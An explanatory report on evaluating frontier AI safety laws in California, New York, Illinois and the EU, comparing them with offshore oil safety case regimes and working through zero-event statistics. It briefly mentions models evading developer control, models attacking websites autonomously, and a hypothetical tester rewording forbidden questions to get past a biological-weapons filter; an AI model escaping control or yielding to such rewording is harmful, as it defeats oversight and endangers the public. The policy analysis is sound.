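# Evaluating frontier AI safety regulation when catastrophes are rare or unprecedented

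## What is being evaluated, and what would count as success?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have written rules to keep the models from contributing to disasters such as the release of a biological weapon, a large cyberattack that no human directs, or a model's escape from its developer's control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have put some of those rules into law. No disaster on the scale that the American laws describe has happened, so evaluators can't use the usual method of judging a safety law, which is to count accidents before and after it.

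Regulators of offshore oil, nuclear power and aviation have faced a milder form of this difficulty, because major accidents in those industries are rare but do happen. For decades, several of these regulators have required operators to argue in writing that their installations are safe. People working on AI policy have borrowed this practice and its name, the safety case.

### Safety cases, frameworks and laws

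A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts and sketch how a developer might fill them in for a model that it plans to offer to the public:

- Objective: the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year.
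- Argument: the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a set of "red lines".
- Evidence: test results for each red line, the reports of outside experts who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much better the model could become after release.
- Scope: anyone with a free account can use the model online, and the developer monitors for misuse. The case expires once the model has improved by more than a stated margin.

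Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but it shows why the argument is hard to review. The conclusion involves a probability of one in ten million per year, which no test measures. The evidence is mostly test scores and expert opinion, so a reviewer has to judge every step from that evidence to the conclusion.

Under a safety case regime, the law requires operators to submit a safety case, which a regulator must accept before operation begins. Britain's offshore oil and gas installations have worked under one since the 1990s. Evaluators can judge a single safety case by checking its argument for flaws. But a regime also includes the inspectors, the refusals, the cost and the paperwork, so evaluating it means finding out whether the whole industry became safer than it would otherwise have been. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly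 consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

A developer framework is a company's published set of rules for which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. It applies to all of the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. An outsider can check whether the company kept that promise, but keeping it doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place or that the safeguards are strong enough. A proper safety case would have to include arguments for both.

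The AI laws passed so far mostly require developers to have such frameworks and make them public. None of the four laws described below creates a safety case regime, in which a regulator must accept a developer's argument that a model is safe before the developer can release it. Evaluating these laws therefore means assessing what a legal duty adds to rules that companies largely write for themselves.

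### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

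*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, requires such a company to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements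 about how it manages catastrophic risk. The legislature set no maximum level of risk and left each company to choose its own thresholds.

The legislature did put numbers on the kind of harm it had in mind. A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

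- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. The threshold applies to single incidents, so a hundred separate poisonings with one death each would not count either, however much a model had helped.

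The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition and repeats most of California's duties. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services implements the act and receives companies' reports, and the attorney general can sue large developers for fines if they break their duties. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with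 California* compares these fines with California's cap of $1 million per violation.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It combines California's duties with a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that lawmakers in California and New York had considered and dropped. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The law firm Cooley reads this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate. More important for evaluation, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws are so similar, and developers so unlikely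 to run separate versions of a model for each state, that the laws together amount to a national standard.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the act's structure in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws and proposals. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the act as adopted gave the European Commission the power to fine model providers from August 2026. The act gives little detail on how to comply, which is left to a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories agree, among other things, to have outsiders evaluate their models unless a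 model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Under the act, a "serious incident" can be a single death, a breach of fundamental rights or a disruption of critical infrastructure, so a year with no catastrophe as California defines it could still include many serious incidents as the EU defines them.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Training compute that triggers the main duties | Outside check | Source |
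|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Optional; the developer discloses its extent | Goodwin; AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Optional; the developer discloses its extent | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 | Above 10^26 operations | Yearly audit of compliance | Davis Wright Tremaine; Illinois General Assembly |
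| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | In force | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Outside evaluation of models under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | CSIS |

The tenfold gap in the compute column greatly changes how many models there are to study. Using public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are rough because developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

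As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws, but it still could. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By late November Congress was weighing a federal floor, a minimum that would leave room for state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick think a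 federal standard is possible once Democrats take over both chambers in January, but they do not expect the midterm elections to end the patchwork of state laws. An override in 2027 could end the Illinois audits before the first one starts, which would make the state laws harder to evaluate.

### From a rule to a catastrophe that does not happen

A law cannot prevent a pandemic directly. It works, if it works, through a chain:

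rule → company practice → model and safeguard properties → incidents → catastrophe

The rule changes what a company does. For example, the company might test more, delay a release, or hire a security team. Those practices change the model or the safeguards around it, so that the model refuses dangerous requests more reliably or its weights are harder to steal. Better safeguards should lead to fewer and smaller incidents, which should lower the chance that one grows into a catastrophe. Each step is a causal claim that could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

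Under the Illinois law, a company can pass its audit with a safeguard that doesn't work. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to install a filter on any model that scores above a threshold. A new model scores above it, and the engineers install the filter. The auditor inspects the test records, finds the filter running and reports substantial compliance. A month later, a tester rewords the forbidden questions and gets the answers within an afternoon. The rule changed the company's practice but did not produce an effective safeguard, and the audit report is still accurate. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, acknowledges that the audit verifies that a developer follows its own framework but does not assess what the model can do or whether its safeguards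 are adequate.

What a law must achieve to count as a success depends partly on what lawmakers intended. California's legislature declared that it meant SB 53 to "create more transparency", and added that safety would depend in part on the care developers take. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Acting early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed without lowering risk at all, provided the disclosures help someone write a better rule. That seems a fair test for a first law, but passing it would be a weak basis for telling the public that the danger is under control, since the risk could keep growing while the state collects excellent reports about it.

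### Four separate questions

Arguments about whether AI regulation "works" tend to slide between four questions:

- Did companies obey the rule?
- Did their practice change?
- Did the risk fall?
- Did the rule cause the fall?

Compliance is the easiest to check, but because companies write their own standards, a table of compliance rates might rank the least ambitious company first. A company that promises monthly tests breaks its framework if it misses one, while a company that promises only to consider testing can hardly break its framework at all. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a real example of such wording, "we may also solicit external expert input", and observes that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

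Companies could also comply fully with the law without changing what they do. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and Buhl and colleagues found four companies with published frameworks in 2024, more than a year before the law took effect. If those companies still publish frameworks in 2026, that alone does not show that the law changed anything. Evidence of change would have to come from a company that had no framework and now has one, or from a commitment that a company would have quietly dropped if it had not had to publish a justification.

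Risk is even harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe it directly and it changes for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as models becoming more capable every few months. Evaluators therefore need to consider the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 before a law passes. Two years later, models are far more capable and the chance is 2 in 1,000, but without the law it would have been 4 in 1,000. The law halved the risk, but a before-and-after comparison would make it look like a failure because the risk doubled. Risk can also fall because of a new safety technique, and people may credit a useless law. So in the last two questions, a "fall" has to mean a fall below what the risk would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe.

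Attribution means showing that a particular rule caused a change, rather than something else that happened at the same time. This is unusually hard for frontier AI. CSIS describes the state laws, the European Code and the companies' own frameworks as having developed together, with many of the same firms, academics and advocacy groups contributing to each. If a developer tightens its safeguards in 2027, it may be responding to rules in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, to its customers, to a frightening result from its own tests, or to several of these at once.

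The base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined population over a defined period, before any intervention. Road-safety researchers can start from crashes per million kilometres driven. For catastrophes as SB 53 defines them, the number of events is zero, and even the choice of population is debatable, since one could count models, companies, users or months of operation. CSIS lists three models above California's threshold, and the earliest came out in February 2025, less than eleven months before the law took effect. That record is too short to yield any rate that the law could then have lowered.

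## What did evaluations of industrial safety case regimes show?

On 6 July 1988, gas leaking from a pump on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the British North Sea, caught fire and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people and led to a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen. In November 1990 he published 106 recommendations, including a safety case regime for offshore oil and gas. The regime took effect on 31 May 1993, and existing installations had until the end of November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted.

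People who evaluated this regime couldn't isolate what the safety case contributed, even though they had advantages that anyone evaluating an AI law today lacks: a disaster on record, thousands of smaller accidents to count, and installations that stay in place for decades.

### Reforms that came in a bundle

The safety case was only one of many changes after Piper Alpha. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated most other workplaces. Two rules from 1989 dealt with safety representatives and required operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines, respectively. Rules on fire, explosion and emergency response followed in 1995. Many companies also made changes before they had to.

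Disasters often lead governments to introduce several reforms at once. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the American government created a new offshore regulator and required every operator to run a safety management system (Transportation Research Board, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, 2018). Combining reforms is a sensible response to a disaster, but it leaves an evaluator with only one before-and-after comparison for many changes.

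*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) was the Health and Safety Executive's assessment of its own rules two years after they took effect. For the evaluation, nineteen companies reported £878 million of extra safety spending from 1988 to 1992, before the safety case rules applied, and £971 million from 1992 to 1995 on the Cullen recommendations and the safety case rules. The early spending peaked in 1990 at £392 million, three quarters of which went on shutdown valves that a different regulation required.

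So there is no good baseline year for measuring the effect of the safety case. Comparing 1988 with 1995 attributes the effect of the valves to the safety case, while comparing 1992 with 1995 leaves out the work that companies did early because they knew from Cullen's report what the law would soon require.

### What managers, workers and inspectors reported in 1995

The interim evaluation drew on five studies. The University of Aberdeen surveyed senior managers and offshore workers, and also surveyed the costs of compliance. The regulator's staff studied how companies had responded to its reviews and how far risk had fallen. The regulator used outside researchers for the surveys partly so that people would answer frankly.

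The Aberdeen researchers asked 21 companies what had changed the way they managed safety. Nine said the safety case rules had directly influenced their management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. But the Cullen report had recommended the safety case rules, so a company that rebuilt its systems in 1991 because it expected the law would probably have named Cullen. The reform therefore changed practice at 9 companies, or at 19 if one counts those ten. Managers within the same company disagreed about how much the rules had mattered, and one respondent called their arrival a "happy coincidence" for changes already under way. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, so the survey may underrepresent the firms that managers thought the paperwork burdened most.

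For the workers' survey, the researchers handed out questionnaires at heliports and on flights to the rigs, and 1,102 people returned them. Of the respondents, 72% said the requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and fewer than 1% said it made them less confident. However, almost a quarter of the sample mistakenly thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator, and more than a fifth mistakenly thought that the regulator wrote it. The workers' confidence may have been justified, but for many of them it rested on a misunderstanding of what a safety case was.

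The costs of the safety case rules were easier to estimate than the benefits. The researchers estimated that the industry would spend £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the rules by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range that government economists had forecast. Companies could put a money value on less than £20 million of benefits. The economists had expected £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion of benefits by 2006. Although the law was written in response to 167 deaths, they expected only £1.1 billion of those benefits to come from a lower chance of catastrophe. The rest was to come from fewer ordinary accidents, which happen often enough to count.

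The most persuasive evidence of an effect is in the regulator's records of its own reviews. By March 1995, its staff had sent companies 13 notes about problems the companies had to solve before the regulator would accept their safety cases, and another 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Some led to identifiable changes. The regulator questioned whether a floating platform's moorings could fail catastrophically, and the operator replaced six mooring lines. It objected that the owner of a drilling rig had not shown that the risks were tolerable, and the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

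In each example, the owner made a specific change after a specific objection, and it is hard to see why the owner would have acted then otherwise. The records don't show how many lives the changes saved. They also leave out whatever companies fixed before submitting a safety case because they expected awkward questions. The Health and Safety Executive thought this effect might be as large as the direct one.

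### Thirteen safety cases and a predicted fall of 70%

The regulator also tried to measure risk itself. It found 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after each operator's planned improvements. The operators had estimated an "individual risk" for each installation, the chance that a given worker dies there in a year. The regulator multiplied this by the size of the workforce to predict the number of deaths. It assumed the workforce was twice the number of people on board, because for every worker offshore there is another on leave.

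One of the 13 was a steel platform that started up in 1978 and had 155 people on board, which makes a workforce of 310. Its operator put the individual risk at 3.9 in 1,000 before the planned work and 0.83 in 1,000 after it:

- Before: 310 × 0.0039 = 1.21 predicted deaths a year
- After: 310 × 0.00083 = 0.26 predicted deaths a year

The same calculation for every installation gives these results:

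| Installation | Workforce | Predicted deaths a year, before | Predicted deaths a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel platform, 1978 (155 on board) | 310 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Steel platform, 1978 (214 on board) | 428 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Concrete platform, 1970 | 366 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| The other ten together | 1,150 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| All thirteen | 2,254 | 3.96 | 1.12 |

The regulator's published totals differ slightly from the sum of its rows. It reported a fall from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, or "about 70 per cent", and noted that 82% of the fall came from the three old platforms in the table. The predicted fall on the other ten was a little over half. The operator of one of these ten, a small installation that usually had no crew, predicted no change.

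Both columns came from models, and the second described installations as they would be once the operators had finished the planned work. No one had observed the fall by counting deaths on these platforms before and after. The operators supplied the estimates while trying to persuade the regulator to let them continue operating, so they had a reason to make the second column look good. The regulator's staff had also picked the 13 cases because the numbers were available, and had not tested whether those cases were typical.

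The starting figure looks doubtful too. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. If their estimated risk had been typical, there would have been about 50 deaths a year in British waters, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain had had one disaster of that size since production began in the late 1960s. The three old platforms may have been unusually dangerous, or the models may have overestimated the initial risk, which would exaggerate the improvement.

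The Health and Safety Executive argued that errors in such models tend to cancel out when one compares the figures before and after a change. This holds for errors that affect both figures equally, such as an estimate of gas leaks that is double the true number. But if an operator overestimates how well a new fire wall will work, only the "after" figure is wrong, and the predicted improvement is too large.

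Even if the 70% fall were accurate, the law alone would not have caused it, because the three old platforms were undergoing major rebuilding, partly for commercial reasons. The regulator's staff acknowledged that "It is difficult to attribute specific risk reductions to particular driving forces." They also warned that the figures rested on "calculations and judgements made by the operator's personnel and contractors", and that firmer conclusions would come "only by looking at the record at some time in the future". The summary at the front of the evaluation reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but the study itself had found only the potential for one.

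### Gas leaks from 1995 to 2011

British governments have since had to review these regulations by law, but the most thorough look at the record is *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by the University of Aberdeen economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. They studied hydrocarbon releases, which are escapes of oil or gas. A release is a precursor event because it can lead to a fire or explosion if it ignites, as happened on Piper Alpha. Releases are also common enough to analyse statistically. Companies reported 4,294 between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major.

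The economists grouped installations by type, location, water depth and age, and modelled the number of releases in each group in each year from 1995 to 2011. In simplified form, the model is:

expected releases = number of installations × exp(a + b × year + effects of type, location, depth and age)

The number b measures how the release rate changed from year to year among otherwise similar installations. The controls were needed because the mix of installations was changing. For example, releases were about 70% more common in water deeper than 100 metres, so a shift towards deep water could hide a real improvement. The economists reasoned that b should be negative if the safety case regime was working.

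The estimated release rate fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. A second version of the model, which allows for more random variation in the counts, gave a fall of 3.6% a year. Both results were statistically significant.

The estimates were also sensitive to the price of oil, which affects how much companies can spend on maintenance. When Acheampong and colleagues accounted for it, the yearly fall shrank to 0.8% in the first version and grew to 5.1% in the second, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Oil prices rose over much of the same period, so their effect is hard to separate from that of time.

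The timing also makes it unclear whether the safety case regime reduced releases. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, the release rate stayed within about 10% of its 1995 level until 2005. It was 26% below that level in 2006 and about 40% below by 2008. The regime could have taken more than ten years to have an effect, since a regulator may take time to learn its job, but some cause from the mid-2000s would explain the drop equally well. The estimate for 2011 was nearly five times the 1995 level. They do not explain this increase, which is probably an artefact of the data, because their unadjusted counts show major releases still falling.

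There is a more basic problem, which better data for those years would not solve. The law took effect in 1993 and the study starts in 1995, by which time the rules covered every installation in British waters. The economists had no earlier period and no exempt installations to compare with, so b captures everything that changed over time, including technology, industry campaigns, inspection and reporting habits. Two imaginary histories show how badly this could mislead:

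- The law halves the number of releases in 1993 and they stay at the new level. From 1995 onwards the trend is flat, and the law looks useless.
- The law does nothing, but equipment gets 3% better every year. The trend slopes down, and the law looks like a success.

The decline may reflect the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case regime, as the paper concludes, but the data can't distinguish this explanation from the second history.

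### Six rigs, before and after

A comparison group would help, and Ali (2019) tried to provide one in a University of Hull master's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry*. The thesis is about a state-owned drilling company in the Middle East where Ali worked as an office supervisor. The country recommended safety cases but did not require them, so no regulator checked the company's safety cases.

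Six of the company's onshore rigs received safety cases in late 2015. Ali counted accidents on them for two years before and two years after:

| | 2014–2015 | 2016–2017 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Other incidents | 28 | 35 | 0.489 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Ali concluded that safety cases without a regulator had been "evidently proven ineffective".

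The study was too small to detect even the complete elimination of major accidents. If the six rigs had gone through 2016 and 2017 without a single one, Ali's own test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. For other incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 110%, which is too wide to show whether the safety cases reduced or increased them.

The control group does not strengthen this result, because Ali did not compare it with these six onshore rigs. He compared four offshore rigs without safety cases with two offshore rigs that had had them for years. One of those two had the same number of major accidents as its controls, and the other had four against an average of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Ali himself raises the possibility that crews across the company became more willing to report incidents after 2015. If they did,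 the count for the six onshore rigs could have risen while the rigs became safer.

His survey of rig supervisors is more informative. Of the 42 who answered, 35 said the industry still needed safety cases, but 26 had not read all of their own rig's document, and 32 saw gaps between what it required and what happened on the rig. These answers are a reason to be cautious about the finding that 72% of British workers felt more confident, because people can sincerely support a safety document that has little to do with their daily work.

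Other evaluations that Ali reviews are no more conclusive. The European Commission claimed in 2011 that safety cases could halve the number of major accidents, but the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins objected that the figure had a weak basis. In 2006, researchers who studied Britain's similar rules for onshore sites on the regulator's behalf found no tangible sign that the rules had reduced the risk of major accidents. Such accidents are rare, so this is weak evidence against the rules, and a few years without one would likewise be weak evidence for them.

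### The National Academies' conclusion

The American pipeline regulator asked the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies, to compare ways of regulating dangerous industries. In 2018, the board's committee concluded that the effectiveness of rules against catastrophes is inherently difficult to assess, because changes in the risk of a rare event seldom show up in incident data.

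Deepwater Horizon was its main example. Until 2010, many observers presumed that American offshore regulation was working well. The rules were mostly detailed instructions about particular equipment, and they barely covered dangers that arise when several things go wrong together. According to the committee, this weakness was apparent in principle before the disaster, but it had not yet shown up in accident statistics.

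The committee found that one family of rules is even harder to evaluate than the rest. These rules tell a company to set up a system for managing its overall risk, and leave most of the contents to the company. Safety case regimes belong to this family, and so do the AI laws that require developers to write and follow their own frameworks. The committee gave several reasons for the difficulty:

- Most companies already manage safety somehow, so the benefit of the rule is only whatever it adds.
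- Large companies operate under several countries' rules at once. If a British drilling firm had a good system before it entered American waters, an American rule requiring one may have changed nothing.
- Each company responds in its own way, so even the costs are hard to estimate.
- The effect may fade as planning turns into paperwork. Some people in the offshore industry call this "pencil-whipping".

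The Transportation Research Board argued that some dangers are specific to one site and unknown to the regulator, so only the company can find them. Steady attention to those dangers should make disasters less likely, it said, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically", and it did not conclude that governments should avoid such rules. The committee advised regulators to collect data on near misses and other precursors, which nuclear power and aviation have built into indicator systems. It also warned that such data may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as a legal standard.

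The British safety case regime made companies replace mooring lines and withdraw at least one rig, and it probably improved safety management at many of them. It may well have saved lives, but we can't tell from the accident record how many deaths these changes prevented, so the case for the regime seems to rest on engineering judgement about them.

### What is harder for AI, and what is easier

Some of these obstacles are worse for AI. Offshore engineers could base their models on thousands of recorded leaks and on what fires had done to earlier platforms. Developers have no AI catastrophes to learn from, so a figure such as one in ten million a year, the target in Buhl and colleagues' example, has much less evidence behind it than the doubtful figures in the 13 safety cases.

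There are also fewer AI models to compare than oil platforms, because few models exceed California's threshold. Developers replace their models far more often than oil companies replace platforms. The concrete platform in the table had been running for 25 years when its operator estimated the risk, and inspectors could return to it year after year.

The lack of an acceptance step may turn out to be the most damaging difference. The best evidence from Britain was the record of objections and changes from the regulator's reviews. None of the four AI laws will routinely produce such a record. In this respect they are closer to the case of the Middle Eastern drilling company, which judged its own documents. Illinois's auditors will produce some records, but only of compliance.

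Separating the effects of regulation from other changes is about as hard for AI as it was offshore, since the AI laws and the companies' own safety frameworks developed together. One part of the problem is milder, because no AI catastrophe preceded the AI laws. Offshore, the shock of 167 deaths on Piper Alpha would have made companies more careful under any set of rules, and evaluators could never separate that effect from the effect of the new rules.

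Evaluators of AI laws also still have time to record a baseline. The counts of British gas leaks that the Aberdeen economists used begin in 1992, four years after the disaster, and the missing years can no longer be collected. Before the New York and Illinois duties begin, researchers could document how developers test their models, how long the testing takes and how well their safeguards resist attack. California's law is already in force, so part of the baseline period has passed for the largest developers.

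The biggest advantage is that people can test AI safeguards directly. A tester can attack an AI model's safeguards hundreds of times without hurting anyone, and can repeat the same attacks after the developer changes the safeguards. The British regulator had to rely on the operators' models for the estimated risk of 0.83 in 1,000, because no one could run repeated fire tests on a crewed platform to check it.

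## Why does the absence of AI catastrophes not show that regulation works?

The Aberdeen economists couldn't tell how much the safety case regime had contributed, even with thousands of gas and oil releases to analyse. Evaluators of AI laws have no catastrophes to analyse. A short calculation shows that this absence is only slight evidence that the laws work.

### What zero events can tell us

Surgeons who reported keyhole operations without a single death faced a version of this problem. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that they use the statistician Hanley's rule of thumb that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true probability could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't exclude a death rate of 3%.

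The same rule works for years instead of operations. Suppose catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then e^(−rt). By convention, statisticians take as the upper limit the rate at which so quiet a record would come up only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/t

This is the 95% upper bound. In early December 2026 it gives:

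- Since SB 53 took effect, eleven months ago: 3 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 3.3 catastrophes a year
- Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, four years ago: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 catastrophes a year

At a rate of 3.3 a year, almost every year would bring at least one catastrophe, so the months without one under SB 53 rule out only very high rates. It would take 300 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1% a year, and 30 million to reach the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as an example of a safety target.

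The bound is also a poor tool for judging a law. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, decision makers who use the rule of three to compare interventions can reach incoherent assessments. For the roughly three years between ChatGPT's release and SB 53, the bound was about 1 a year. For the period since, it is 3.3 a year. Anyone who compared the two would conclude that the law had more than tripled the risk, but the bounds differ only because the second period is shorter.

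### A rule that works against a rule that does nothing

A better approach is to ask how much more probable the quiet record is if the rule works than if it does nothing. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% without the rule, and an effective rule would cut it to 1%. After ten quiet years:

- If the rule works: 0.99^10 = 0.904
- If the rule does nothing: 0.98^10 = 0.817
- Ratio: 0.904 ÷ 0.817 ≈ 1.11

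So ten years without a catastrophe favour "it works" over "it does nothing" by about 1.1 to 1. Someone who was 50% confident that the rule works should now be about 53% confident. Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.98, so reaching 20 to 1 from even odds would take ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 295 such years.

The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the world was to begin with:

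| Yearly chance without the rule | Yearly chance with the rule | Odds after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.01 to 1 | about 3,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 1.11 to 1 | 295 |
| 2% | 0% | 1.22 to 1 | 148 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 to 1 | 25 |
| 50% | 25% | 58 to 1 | 7 |

Even if a rule completely removed a 2% annual risk of catastrophe, it would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to show that the rule worked. A catastrophe-free record would probably never show that a rule halving the risk worked, because at the remaining risk of 1% a year, the chance of going 295 years without a catastrophe is only about 5%.

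A third possibility is that there was never much danger. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe was close to zero all along, ten quiet years were practically certain. Those years therefore favour "there was no danger" over "the rule works" by 1 ÷ 0.904, again about 1.1 to 1. A supporter who cites the quiet decade as evidence for the law has to accept that it is equally good evidence that the law was unnecessary.

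### One catastrophe would not settle it either

A catastrophe under one of these laws would be evidence that the law doesn't work, but far from proof, though many people will conclude that the law failed. With the same figures, a catastrophe in a given year is twice as likely if the rule does nothing (2%) as if it works (1%), so someone who was undecided should drop from 50% to 33% confidence that the rule works. It would take 68 years without a catastrophe to cancel that drop. Even a rule that halved the risk as intended would leave a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe within 50 years.

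A catastrophe would also be strong evidence that the danger was real, so it would strengthen the case for having some rule while weakening the case for the existing one.

Investigators would learn more from how the catastrophe happened than from the fact that it did. If the developer had skipped a test it had promised to run, the problem would lie in enforcement. If the model had fallen below the law's compute threshold, the law would not have covered it and so could not have prevented the catastrophe. The evidence against the law would be strongest if the developer had met every requirement and the model had still caused the catastrophe, because the requirements themselves would have been too weak.

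### Why AI is harder than this model

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of catastrophes, but AI's rate is not constant, because models become more capable every few months and more people use them for more things, including crime. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters" while the models attack websites on their own. Four years without a catastrophe, starting with the first version of ChatGPT, provide little evidence about the risk from models that can do this.

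Suppose the rate doubles every year. If it was r in the first year after ChatGPT's release, it was 2r, 4r and 8r in the next three, which makes 15r in total. The rule of three limits that total to 3, so r could be as high as 0.2. The rate for the coming year, 16r, could then be as high as 3.2, compared with 0.75 if the rate were constant. More years without a catastrophe would never bring the bound for the coming year below 3, because with yearly doubling that year always carries slightly more risk than all the past years combined. Nobody has measured how fast the real rate is changing, and better defences could even be lowering it, but evaluators can't assume that it is constant.

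Counting uses of AI instead of years does not rule out a high yearly risk. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in a billion on the risk per conversation. If the risk were that high, another billion conversations next year would lead to three catastrophes on average.

Counting uses also treats each one as an independent trial, but copies of an AI model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. A prompt that defeats the safeguards on one copy will probably work on every other copy. A million safe deployments of one model may therefore be closer to one independent trial than to a million.

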